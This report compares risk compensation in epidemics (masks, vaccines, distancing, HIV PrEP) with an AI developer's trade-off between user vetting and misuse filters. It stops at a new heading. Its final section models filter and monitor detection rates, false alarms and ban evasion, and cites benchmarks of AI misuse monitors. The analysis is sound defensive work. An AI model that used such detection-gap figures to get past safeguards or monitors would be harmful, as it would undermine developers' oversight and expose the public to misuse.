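Governments often subsidise one protection while people remain free to drop another. *Steady-State Social Distancing and Vaccination* (Avery, Chen and McAdams, 2022) studies this for a disease that people can catch repeatedly because immunity wears off. Susceptible people choose how far to distance themselves, and each extra bit of distancing is more burdensome than the last. They can instead get a vaccine that protects them completely for a fixed time. The vaccine is more expensive or inconvenient for some people than for others.

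Two relationships determine the long-run level of infection. People want the vaccine more when more of the population is infected. But the more people are vaccinated, the lower the level of infection that can persist. Only one combination of infection and vaccination satisfies both conditions. (In the published version, Avery, Chen and McAdams (2024) note that several could exist if people valued one another's company.)

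A vaccine subsidy makes more people want the vaccine at any given level of infection. It doesn't change how much an unvaccinated person would distance at that level, so vaccination rises and infection falls.

A subsidy for distancing leads unvaccinated people to keep further apart, which reduces transmission. But it also lowers the cost of staying unvaccinated, so vaccination always falls. Infection may fall or rise, depending on which effect is larger.

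Which effect is larger depends on how many people are close to indifferent about the vaccine. Suppose vaccination is worth 10 to each of 100 people, and a distancing subsidy lowers this to 9 at the current level of infection. If costs range evenly from 0 to 20, the number who want the vaccine falls from 50 to 45. If they range evenly from 9 to 11, it falls from 50 to zero. Demand in the second case is highly elastic, meaning a small change in the vaccine's value greatly changes how many people want it. Infection then rises until enough people want the vaccine again.

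Avery and colleagues plot both outcomes for a subsidy that roughly halves the cost of distancing. Infection starts at 2 per cent, then falls if vaccination costs vary widely and rises if most people's costs lie in a narrow band. The extreme case, in which everyone has the same vaccination cost, shows why it rises. If only some people get vaccinated, going without the vaccine must be exactly as costly as getting it. The subsidy makes going without less costly, so infection has to rise until the two costs are equal again.

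The effect of penalizing unvaccinated people also depends on the penalty. A fine works like a vaccine subsidy, because it makes being unvaccinated more expensive but gives nobody a reason to see fewer people. A ban on certain activities, such as New York City's rule on indoor dining in 2021 and 2022, forces unvaccinated people to distance. Infection falls, but vaccination may rise because people want to avoid the inconvenience, or fall because distancing makes unvaccinated people safer.

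Avery and colleagues conclude that a targeted ban may encourage vaccination less than a crude one. A ban that covers only risky activities that people value little prevents many infections with little inconvenience, so people have less reason to get vaccinated. In January 2022, France also barred unvaccinated people from open-air cafes, where the risk was fairly low. President Macron had said he wanted to annoy the unvaccinated, and this rule did little else, so it worked much like a fine.

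Vaccination resembles vigilance in that it lowers the risk of each contact without removing the contact, as a mask does. But people get vaccinated once and cannot save the protection for risky occasions, and the vaccine in this model is so effective that nobody who has it needs to distance. These results therefore apply best to protections that people adopt in advance and use at every contact.

People's decisions to protect themselves become strategic complements when infection destroys the protection. Cerdeiro gives the example of antivirus software that users have to reinstall after an infection. When other people protect their computers, my own installation is likely to last longer, so I have more reason to pay for it. A population can then settle either on full protection with little infection or on no protection with a lot of infection.

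### Care that protects only its user

Some vaccines make a disease milder without stopping people from passing it on. Avery and colleagues point out that people who get such a vaccine would worry less and distance less, so they might infect more people. Salanié and Treich (2020), in *Public and private incentives for self-protection*, analyse this kind of problem for masks. In their model, a government sets how much protection everyone must use, and people then decide how often to go out. A person's chance of infection depends on how often they and others go out, and on how well the masks work.

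Their first result is that compulsory masks reduce infections only if the elasticity of going out, which measures how strongly people respond to the risk of an outing, is less than one. Suppose masks cut that risk by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, people go out 0.5 per cent more and infections fall by about 0.5 per cent. If it is 2, they go out 2 per cent more and infections rise by about 1 per cent. The quality of the masks affects the size of the change but not its direction. In the worked example of the two-choice game, a person's tenth outing was worth as much as the first. This made people respond extremely strongly to the lower risk, which helps to explain why infections rose sevenfold.

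More infections do not necessarily make people worse off, so Salanié and Treich also ask when a government should push people to protect themselves more than they would choose to. In the simplest version of their model, it should if the elasticity is below the ratio of the protection a mask gives others to the protection it gives the wearer. If masks protect others twice as much as the wearer, the government should encourage more mask-wearing at any elasticity below 2, even though this increases infections when the elasticity is above 1.

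If a mask protects only its wearer, the ratio is zero and the government should discourage masks, which McAdams describes as "taxing vigilance". People already wear masks up to the point where wearing them slightly more would bring them no net benefit, so persuading them to wear masks slightly less leaves them almost no worse off. But they also go out slightly less, because masks and staying home are substitutes, and this makes everyone else safer.

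This argument holds only if the government cannot control how often people go out. If it can limit outings directly, it no longer has to worry that masks will encourage them. Salanié and Treich expect the best policy in that case to combine fewer outings with more protection. They also assume that people judge the risks correctly. People who overestimate how well their masks protect them may go out more than is good for them.

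The strength of people's response can change during an outbreak. In *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (Dasaratha 2022), people continually adjust their activity to the current risk, and each extra bit of activity is worth less to them than the last. Making contacts safer then raises the infection rate only when the risk is high enough. In Dasaratha's main model, this happens once people who have not yet recovered have cut their activity to less than half its normal level, which is also where Salanié and Treich's elasticity passes one. This is most likely near the peak of a severe outbreak. A simple calibration to Covid-19 produces such a period if an infected person would initially infect 7 others, but not if they would infect 2.5.

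### Why infections can stay on a plateau

People also relax as the danger passes, which can keep an epidemic at a middling level for a long time, a state McAdams calls "epidemic limbo". In the earlier simple case, where care removes all risk, the infected share settles at *c*/(β*H*), the cost of care divided by the product of the transmission rate and the harm of an infection. Infections rise when the share is below this level, because nobody takes care, and fall when it is above, because everyone does. At this level, just enough people take care for each infected person to infect one other on average.

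Suppose each infected person would initially infect three others, an infection lasts ten days, and people start taking care when 1 per cent of the population is infected. About two thirds of susceptible people take care at first. That share shrinks as immunity builds, and reaches zero after about 650 days. By then, another 65 per cent of the population has caught the disease.

Changes to the cost of care or the number of contacts have unexpected effects:

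| | Infected share on the plateau | Susceptible people taking care at first | Length of plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 66% | 650 days |
| Care costs half as much | 0.5% | 66% | 1,300 days |
| Closures cut contacts by a fifth | 1.25% | 57% | 450 days |

Making care less burdensome halves the infected share, but it does not increase the fraction of people who take care at first. If more did, infections would fall below the level that makes care worthwhile. Closures raise the infected share because they make each infected person less dangerous to others, so people tolerate more infection before they take care. This is an example of avoidance lowering vigilance, although the avoidance here is compulsory. Closures still reduce the share of the population that catches the disease during the plateau, from 65 per cent to about 56 per cent.

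Voluntary care thus has limits. McAdams cites simulations by Timothy Reluga in which voluntary distancing reduced the total harm of an epidemic by at most 30 per cent. By contrast, a study of a smallpox attack on a population of one million simply assumed that people would quickly reduce transmission by 90 per cent and sustain that reduction, which cut infections in its model from 966,000 to 306.

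The table sets out the assumptions that reverse the usual effects.

| Effect | Usual direction | What reverses it | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's avoidance on their own vigilance | Lowers it | So many contacts that infection is likely even with care | Repeated-risk arithmetic |
| Others' avoidance on one's own avoidance | Lowers it, unless company matters more than infection | Safer people withdraw and the rest find other partners | Kremer |
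| Others' avoidance on one's own vigilance | Lowers it | Safer people withdraw and the rest find other partners | Kremer |
| Others' vigilance on one's own vigilance | Lowers it | Infection destroys the protection | Cerdeiro |
| Greater contagiousness on infections | Raises them | Some people, but not all, buy protection | Goyal and Vigier |
| A distancing subsidy on infections | Lowers them | Many people are nearly indifferent about vaccination | Avery and colleagues |
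| Compulsory masks on infections | Lowers them | The elasticity of going out is above one | Salanié and Treich |
| Encouraging masks on welfare | Raises it | Masks protect only the wearer, and the government cannot limit outings | Salanié and Treich |

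## Field studies of whether people trade one protection for another

The models mostly predict that people who gain one protection will relax another. In his original study, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman looked for this among drivers after American rules required manufacturers to fit safety devices such as seat belts. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without these devices. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, largely because drivers took more risks in response. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents became more common.

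Later research had more encouraging results. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) used data on seat-belt use across the United States. It found that belts saved lives, although fewer than the federal road-safety agency had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

Peltzman had found an almost full offset, which one psychological theory, Gerald Wilde's "risk homeostasis", treats as normal. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024), a review of 47 papers, describes Wilde's idea that people have a preferred level of risk and change their behaviour to get back to it. Taken literally, this means that a safety measure makes people no safer unless it changes the level of risk they prefer.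 The economic models, by contrast, allow an offset of any size.

James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher, set out four conditions for risk compensation in *Risky Business* (2000). People have to notice the safety measure, feel that it makes a difference to them, have a motive to change their behaviour, and have control over that behaviour. For example, a driver who does not know that a car has reinforced doors will not drive faster because of them.

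### Masks and the distance people keep

During the Covid-19 pandemic, several teams measured how far people stood from someone wearing a mask. Standing further away is a form of vigilance, because the meeting still takes place. These experiments therefore test the two-choice game's prediction that one person's care reduces another's.

The prediction held in a 2021 experiment in Paris, reported in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023). Experimenters approached pedestrians at a distance of one metre and asked for directions, wearing a surgical mask in some sessions and not in others, while a colleague recorded how close each pedestrian came. In more than 4,500 interactions, pedestrians came 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. Among those who answered a questionnaire afterwards, pedestrians approached by a masked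 experimenter were also more likely to think that the risk of infection had been low.

A mask muffles speech, so some pedestrians may have stepped closer to hear. But a virtual-reality experiment by the same team, with 64 people, suggests that perceived risk mattered too. Participants approached masked characters 12 to 18 per cent more closely than unmasked ones, and the more they thought the mask reduced the risk, the closer they came. For someone who thought the mask made no difference to the risk, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. This fits Hedlund's condition that people must feel a measure works.

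Aranguren and colleagues also calculated whether standing closer could cancel a mask's protection. They assumed that a mask only halves the risk, and that people who already stand unusually close move another 15 centimetres closer when they or the other person wears one. Even then, the risk was lower with the mask than without it. They had to assume how quickly risk falls with distance, but the margin suggests that standing closer offsets at most part of the protection.

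A similar experiment in Berlin found the opposite effect (Seres, Balleyer and colleagues, 2021, *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic*). In April 2020, before masks became compulsory in shops there, five experimenters joined queues outside shops and post offices. Each tossed a coin to decide whether to wear a mask, then used a phone app to measure how far away the next customer stood. The 300 customers left an average of 162 centimetres behind a masked experimenter and 153 behind an unmasked one. The share who kept the required 150 centimetres was 67 per cent with a mask and 55 per cent without.

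To find out why, the team showed 456 people online a photograph of one of the experimenters, with or without a mask. Respondents thought the masked person would want others to stay 166 centimetres away, compared with 148 for the unmasked person. They did not think the masked person was more likely to be infectious. The customers in Berlin may therefore have been respecting what they took to be the wearer's wishes. If so, the mask made standing close safer but also made it seem less polite.

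Only about 17 per cent of the Berlin customers wore masks themselves, so wearing one probably revealed more about a person than it did in Paris a year later. This may explain some of the difference, but probably not all. Millest and colleagues found three studies that compared voluntary and compulsory mask-wearing, and other people's masks had much the same effect on distance in both periods.

### When a protection also signals danger

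In the largest experiment on masks, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (*Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, 2022) randomly assigned 600 villages in rural Bangladesh either to a campaign for masks or to no campaign. In the campaign villages, workers handed out free masks, explained why they mattered and stopped people in public places who weren't wearing one. Observers recorded how many people wore masks properly and how many kept their distance.

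Mask-wearing was 42 per cent in the campaign villages and 13 per cent in the others. Physical distancing was also higher, at 29 per cent compared with 24. The difference in distancing was greatest in markets. Nobody kept their distance in any mosque, where people stand shoulder to shoulder to pray. Both groups of villages had about the same number of people in public places, so there was no sign that the campaign had led people to go out more.

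Abaluck and colleagues conclude that masks and distancing are complements. But they also suggest that the campaign made people take the pandemic more seriously, which could by itself have increased both precautions, as a bad flu season does. Testing whether masks themselves encourage distancing would require comparing villages that received the same warnings but different numbers of masks. For a government considering a similar campaign, though, the combined effect may be more useful to know.

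A mandate can also serve as a warning. One study in the review by Millest and colleagues followed a mask mandate that began on public transport and was extended to bars and restaurants, then to all public spaces. People paid less attention to distancing after the public transport rule but more after each extension, and they had fewer close contacts as the mandate widened. They may have taken the extensions as a sign that the danger was growing.

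*No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* (Liebst, Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues, 2022) partly separates the effect of the rule from that of the warning. In August 2020, Amsterdam and Rotterdam made masks compulsory in some crowded streets but not in others they had considered. People in both kinds of street had heard the same national news. Security footage showed that mask-wearing rose from 3 to 39 per cent in the streets with the rule. Compared with the other streets, these streets did not become significantly more or less crowded, and people did not come within 1.5 metres of a stranger significantly more or less often.

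This might mean that people did not want to compensate, or that they had little opportunity to. Crowding strongly predicted whether people came too close, and people in a packed shopping street have limited control over their distance from others, so Hedlund's condition about control was only partly met.

### Masks and time away from home

Staying at home is avoidance, so measuring how masks affect it tests the trade-off between avoidance and vigilance more directly. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used location data from American phones for the two weeks before and after states and counties introduced mask rules. People spent about 10 to 12 fewer minutes a day at home after a rule for the general public, and 17 to 24 fewer after a rule for staff in businesses. Visits to restaurants increased.

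Masks would not have to be very good to offset the extra time people spend out under a mask rule. If people normally spend six hours a day out and the rule adds 20 minutes, their time out rises by about 6 per cent. If everyone does the same, contacts rise by about 11 per cent, because each person is out more and meets others who are out more. Masks then reduce infections overall if they cut the risk of each contact by more than about 10 per cent. But the calculation treats all time out alike, and people take their masks off to eat in restaurants. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether transmission rose or fell.

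The effect of a mask rule is also hard to separate from people's growing weariness with staying at home. *Accounting for behavioral responses during a flu epidemic using home television viewing* (Springborn, Chowell and colleagues, 2015) documented this weariness in Mexico City during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Television viewing, the study's measure of time at home, averaged 14 per cent above normal while schools and restaurants were closed, but began to fall before the closures ended. Any protection introduced during such a decline will appear to have caused people to go out. Yan and colleagues allowed for the time since each stay-at-home order and still found an effect of masks. When they compared neighbouring states with and without a mask rule, most pairs showed the same effect, but some showed the reverse.

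### Vaccination and the problem of cautious people

*The effect of COVID-19 vaccination on change in contact* (Liu, Siegler and colleagues, 2025) shows how substitutes can look like complements when cautious people are more likely to use both protections. The study surveyed 2,403 American adults four times between August 2020 and April 2022. In the summer of 2021, fully vaccinated people reported about 11 contacts a day and unvaccinated people about 15. A researcher with only the data from that summer might conclude that vaccination makes people more careful.

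Following the same people over time gives the opposite result. Daily contacts rose in every group as the pandemic went on, but they rose by 1.93 more among people who completed their vaccination between two surveys than among those who remained unvaccinated (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 3.59). Vaccinated people had fewer contacts because they were more cautious to begin with, and they gave up some of that caution after vaccination.

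Differences between people can also be mistaken for substitution. Goyal and Vigier cite a British survey in which people who had new partners more often also used condoms more, which they treat as consistent with their model. But in the same survey, single people had more partners and used condoms more than couples who lived together. Couples may stop using condoms because they trust each other or want children, without weighing condoms against the number of partners.

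Buckell, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK*, reduced the problem by leaving out people who never got vaccinated. They followed 161,309 adults under 65 and compared trends in their behaviour before and after their first dose. They found no lasting increase in contacts, home visits or work outside the home. Physical contacts rose briefly around the day of vaccination, probably because the injection counted as one.

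Timing may partly explain the different results in Britain and the United States. The British comparison covers the 50 days after a first dose, while the American surveys were months apart. The American effect was also clearest after a full course. In addition, British restrictions in early 2021 left people with less control over whom they met.

In Britain, Buckell and colleagues did find that people responded to the vaccination of others. As the share of a region's population with a first dose rose from zero to 25 per cent, the chance that a person had visited someone else's home in the past week rose from 17 to 21 per cent. Physical contact with people over 70 was rare until about 5 per cent of the population had a dose, then increased quickly. This fits the prediction that other people's vigilance lowers one's own avoidance. However, the government was changing its guidance as vaccination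 spread, and the team could not fully separate the effects of the two. Liu and colleagues found no evidence that vaccination rates in a person's county affected their contacts.

### HIV drugs and condoms

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug people take to prevent HIV infection. They can use it in place of condoms, which are another form of vigilance, or it can encourage them to have more partners, which reduces avoidance.

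The usual placebo-controlled drug trial cannot detect either response. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) explains that participants do not know whether they have the real drug, so both groups feel equally protected and any change in behaviour should be the same in both. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) tried to get round this by comparing participants who believed they had the drug with those who believed they had the placebo. It found no sign of risk compensation, but 1,429 participants had not guessed either way, and nobody yet knew how well the drug worked.

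The best test is an English trial in which participants knew whether they were taking the drug. McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, assigned 544 men who have sex with men to start PrEP either immediately or a year later. During the waiting period, 3 men in the immediate group and 20 in the deferred group caught HIV, an 86 per cent lower infection rate with immediate PrEP. That figure includes the effect of any riskier behaviour, so such behaviour did not fully offset the drug's protection among these men.

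There were some signs that men partly replaced condoms with PrEP. After a year, the two groups had similar numbers of partners, but slightly more of the men on PrEP reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners. The rate of other sexually transmitted infections did not differ between the groups once the researchers allowed for how often the men had been screened.

The trial admitted only men who had recently had sex without a condom and expected to do so again, so many of them had little condom use to give up. Dunn and Glidden point out that the trials left out the people most able to switch from condoms to PrEP, those who always use condoms. If these people stop using condoms once they can get PrEP, researchers will find the change hard to detect.

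Studies without a randomised comparison disagree widely. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users in Madrid for two years and found that condom use fell while the number of partners stayed stable. This looks like one form of vigilance (PrEP) replacing another (condoms), with no change in avoidance. PrEP does not protect against gonorrhoea or chlamydia, and both were very common among these users. But *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation* notes that sex without condoms had been increasing among American men who have sex with men since the early 2000s, before PrEP was available. If Madrid had a similar trend, PrEP may not explain all of the fall in condom use.

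In Kenya and Uganda, by contrast, people took fewer sexual risks after starting PrEP, medication that helps prevent HIV infection. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation* covered 1,013 people whose partners had HIV. In the month after they started PrEP, the share of couples who had sex without a condom fell from 65 to 32 per cent, and it stayed near that level for two years. As in Bangladesh, people received the protection together with a reminder of the danger. They knew that their partners were infected, and joining a prevention programme may have made them more careful in general.

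### How often people substitute, and by how much

The review by Millest and colleagues gives the best available count for masks. The table sorts the main groups of studies by whether masks or mask rules were associated with less of another precaution.

| Other precaution | Kind of study | Less of it | No clear change, or more of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a distance | Laboratory experiments | 11 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
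| Keeping a distance | Field experiments | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Staying at home | Comparisons around mask rules | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Not touching one's face | Field experiment and observation | 1 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

(Two of the studies in the "less" column, one in the laboratory and one in the field, found the effect only for some people or situations. The review's searches ended before the large Paris experiment came out.)

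The field experiments deserve more weight on this question because laboratory participants usually chose a distance on a screen, with no real risk of infection and plenty of time to guess what the researchers were interested in. One laboratory study also measured the distance people kept when masks were not an issue. Participants stood at about this distance from masked people and further away from unmasked ones. So when people stand closer to someone in a mask than to someone without one, they may be backing away from the danger of the unmasked person rather than becoming careless around the masked one.

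Staying at home declined in half of the comparisons, the most consistent real-world evidence of substitution for any precaution. It is also the case closest to the models, because it involves a trade-off between avoidance and vigilance. People gain more by going out than by standing a few centimetres closer to a stranger, so they have a stronger motive to stop staying at home than to relax their distancing.

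Where substitution appears, it is usually much smaller than in the worked example in which infections rose sevenfold. Participants in the American vaccination study started with an average of 8.4 contacts a day, so 1.93 more is an increase of about 23 per cent. If the vaccine halves the risk of infection at each contact, as Liu and colleagues assume in their main analysis, a vaccinated person's total risk falls by roughly 39 per cent rather than 50. The extra contacts cancel a little under a quarter of the protection. The elasticity, as Salanié and Treich define it, is about 0.3, well below one, the value at which a protection stops reducing infections. At the top of the confidence interval it is about 0.5.

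The infection data support the same conclusion. In Bangladesh, about 9 per cent fewer people had both Covid-19 symptoms and antibodies to the virus in villages with the mask campaign than in villages without it. That difference includes the effect of any changes in behaviour the campaign caused.

Nearly all of these studies test whether more vigilance changes other behavior. Millest and colleagues deliberately excluded papers on how other precautions affect mask-wearing. There is much less evidence on whether people made to stay at home take less care when they do go out. This cannot be inferred from the studies of masks and vaccines, because the effect may run in only one direction when care takes effort or money at each contact.

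## A model of one developer choosing both controls

An AI developer's choice between access restrictions and in-use safeguards differs from a person's choice between staying at home and wearing a mask because misusers adapt, most of the harm falls on outsiders, and one company sets both controls for everyone. The calculations below allow for these differences. Except where a source is cited, they are this report's own simplified working.

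Misusers' responses affect how strict a control should be. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied how firms should tune software that looks for intruders in their networks. Firms that treated the rate of attacks as fixed often set detection too strictly or too loosely, and they usually had higher costs than if they had allowed for attackers' responses. But allowing for responses requires estimating what attackers gain and lose, which is harder than estimating how often attacks happen.

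A developer will tend to spend too little on both controls because some of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders. If a successful misuse does harm *H* and the developer counts only a share *s* of it, preventing one case is worth *sH* to the developer but *H* to society.

This problem is simpler to model than an epidemic, in which millions of people respond to one another's precautions. Here a single developer adjusts both vetting and filtering, so we need only calculate how one control changes what the developer gains from the other.

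### Two barriers in a row

Suppose again that an access check excludes 90 per cent of misusers and a filter stops 90 per cent of those who reach it. With 1,000 misusers, the numbers are as follows.

| Controls | Misusers admitted | Misusers who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Access check only | 100 | 100 |
| Filter only | 1,000 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 10 |

The filter prevents 900 cases on its own but only 90 when the check is already in place, so the two controls are substitutes. If the filter costs as much as the developer would pay to prevent 200 cases, it is worth running alone but not worth adding to the check.

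People who can pass an identity check may also be better at getting past filters. If the filter stopped only half of them, it would prevent 50 cases. Even if it stopped all of them, it would prevent only 100, far fewer than the 900 it prevents without the check. As long as the check does not change which people the filter can stop, anyone the filter stops after the check would also have been stopped without it. The controls can be complements in preventing misuse only if one changes how well the other works or misusers respond to the combined burden of both.

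Displacement reduces the value of both controls without changing this relationship. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that restricting one company's model does little to prevent misuse overall once similar capabilities are widely available. If 60 per cent of the people either control stops get the same help elsewhere, the filter prevents 360 cases alone and 36 behind the check, which is still a tenth as many.

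### Bans that last

An identity check can improve another control by making bans last. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives this as one reason to run know-your-customer checks, alongside deterring misusers and letting legitimate researchers use capabilities too risky to offer everyone.

Suppose a developer improves its monitoring so that it detects 80 per cent of misusers instead of 50 per cent, and bans everyone it detects. A ban "sticks" if the banned person does not return under another account.

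| | Removed at 50% detection | Removed at 80% detection | Gain from better detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans stick 10% of the time | 5 per 100 | 8 per 100 | 3 per 100 |
| Bans stick 90% of the time | 45 per 100 | 72 per 100 | 27 per 100 |

If verified identity raises the share of detected misusers who are kept out from 10 to 90 per cent, it makes better detection nine times as valuable. The controls are complements because removing a misuser requires both detecting them and keeping them out, and each control handles one of these steps.

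But the identity check may also turn misusers away at the start, which leaves fewer for monitoring to find. With 1,000 misusers and no check, better detection removes 30 more. If the check excludes half of the misusers and makes 90 per cent of bans stick, better detection removes 135 more of the remaining 500. If the check instead excludes 90 per cent, only 100 remain, and better detection removes 27 more. The two effects cancel when the check excludes about 89 per cent. The check therefore complements monitoring if it lets most misusers in once but stops them from returning after a ban, and substitutes for monitoring if it excludes almost all of them at the start.

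### False alarms and vetted users

Filters also flag legitimate requests by mistake. Suppose a filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate ones. The table shows what happens to 10 million requests.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | About 10,000 | About 9% |
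| 1 in a million | 9 or 10 | About 10,000 | About 0.1% |

The filter is equally accurate in both rows, but harmful requests are rarer in the second. Judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring the rarity of the danger is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, of which about 20 came from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged about 1 in 100,000 innocent records, only two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught 70 per cent of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58 per cent. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do, because staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

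Vetting can make misuse rarer among the remaining users, so the filter blocks more legitimate requests for each harmful one it catches. When 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the filter blocks about 11 legitimate requests for each harmful one, so it is worth running if answering a harmful request is at least 11 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one. When 1 in a million is harmful, it blocks about 1,050 legitimate requests for each harmful one, so answering a harmful request has to be about 1,050 times as bad. Vetting therefore weakens the case for strict filters. A developer might reasonably drop a filter against minor fraud for vetted customers but keep one against help with biological weapons, where the possible harm is vastly greater than the harm of refusing a legitimate request.

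The assumed rate of 0.1 per cent is hard to meet. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai and found that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. If nearly all the extra refusals were mistakes, the same rate applied to single requests, and 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, a filter that caught 95 per cent of misuse would block about 40 legitimate requests for each harmful one.

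A developer can also reduce the problem by screening requests instead of vetting users. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) first runs a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, then runs a fuller check on the requests it flags. If the classifier flagged nearly all harmful requests but only a tenth of legitimate ones, harmful requests would be about ten times as common among the flagged requests as among all requests.

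Tests of monitors can mislead if they assume that misconduct is common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict that an AI model is about to act unethically, assumes that 8 per cent of cases are bad. A monitor counts as informative if it catches at least three-quarters of the bad cases and at least 70 per cent of its flags are correct. A monitor that barely met this standard would wrongly flag nearly 3 per cent of innocent cases. If 1 case in 10,000 were bad, only about 1 in 370 of its flags would be correct.

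Correct flags can also waste reviewers' time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors flagged many users whose harmful requests the model was about to refuse anyway. Reviewing these flags doesn't prevent harmful answers, because the model's refusal already does. The paper cautions against treating its benchmark scores as evidence that the monitors are ready to control real traffic.

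### When vetting leaves the filter unchanged

Vetting makes misusers a smaller proportion of users only if it excludes a larger share of them than of legitimate users. A waiting list that admits one applicant in ten at random cuts both groups equally, so the proportion of flags that are correct stays the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes checks that could tell the groups apart. A developer could verify applicants' identity and trustworthiness and review their statements of intended use, much as universities review proposals for research that could be misused.

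In symbols, let *x* be the share of misusers that the check excludes, and *e*(*x*) the share of legitimate users it excludes along with them. Let *y* be the share of harmful attempts that the filter stops. There are *M* misusers and *N* legitimate users. Each admitted legitimate user is worth *b* to the developer, less the cost *g*(*y*) of wrongly refused requests. Leaving aside the cost of running the controls, the developer's payoff is

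*U* = *N*(1 − *e*(*x*))(*b* − *g*(*y*)) − *sHM*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

and the cross derivative is

∂²*U* / ∂*x* ∂*y* = *N* *e*′(*x*) *g*′(*y*) − *sHM*

The negative term is the overlap between the two barriers. The positive term arises because a check that turns away legitimate customers leaves fewer whom the filter would inconvenience. Similarly, if wearing a mask makes meetings less pleasant, people give up less by staying at home.

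With a random waiting list, *e*(*x*) equals *x*, and the marginal benefit of filtering becomes

∂*U*/∂*y* = (1 − *x*)[*sHM* − *N* *g*′(*y*)]

The best filter makes the bracket zero, and the bracket does not contain *x*. Shortening the waiting list therefore does not change the best filter. Similarly, in the epidemic game, going out less did not affect how much care people took when each contact required its own care. If the check excludes a larger share of misusers than of legitimate users, the best filter is looser than it would be without the check.

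This holds for the users who pass the check, but the filter for everyone else may need to become stricter. Some questions, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A filter that sees only the question has to refuse some researchers or help some misusers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes refusing such questions by default and answering them for users with the right credentials. In one illustration, basic biology is open to all, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

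Strict filtering then burdens legitimate users less, because a researcher who gets a refusal can apply for verification. It also catches more misuse for each legitimate question it flags. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of these sensitive questions is harmful, and nine tenths of the legitimate questions come from people who get verified. If no misuser gets verified, about 1 in 1,000 of the remaining questions is harmful, and the share of the filter's flags that are correct rises from 9 per cent to nearly half. Kremer found the same effect when cautious people withdraw from the pool of sexual partners. Vetting and filtering can therefore be substitutes when a user is verified and complements when a user is not.

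Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. But nobody has tested the whole scheme. It would also link people's identities to their questions and could exclude researchers in countries that do not issue suitable certificates.

### Working to a fixed risk limit

So far the developer has weighed each case prevented against its cost. It might instead set a maximum level of risk and look for the cheapest way to stay within it. With the original 1,000 misusers and two barriers that each stop 90 per cent, its choice of barriers depends on that limit.

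| Most successful cases allowed | Controls needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Neither |
| 100 | Either one |
| 10 | Both |

At a limit of 100, a developer with an access check gains nothing from adding a filter, because the check already satisfies the limit. At a limit of 10, the developer needs both controls to release, so each is no use to it without the other. The filter prevents the same number of cases under either limit, 900 alone and 90 behind the check. But at a limit of 10, the developer values preventing the 90 more than the 900, because only preventing the 90 brings it within the limit.

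Developers can trade strength in one control for strength in the other even when they need both. To stay within a limit *T*, they need *M*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) ≤ *T*. With a limit of 10, if the check excludes 95 per cent of misusers, the filter needs to stop only 80 per cent of the rest. A greater threat has the same effect as a tighter limit. If 10,000 people try to misuse the model, two equally strong controls must each stop 90 per cent to meet a limit of 100.

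AI companies' published safety policies contain rules of both kinds. According to Bengio and colleagues, when the South Korean company Naver identifies a risk, it either opens the system only to authorised users or withholds it until further safety measures are in place. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, calls for filtering, monitoring and access controls together at its second risk level. These policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and there is no established way to check a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release.

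### A safety case with a numerical limit

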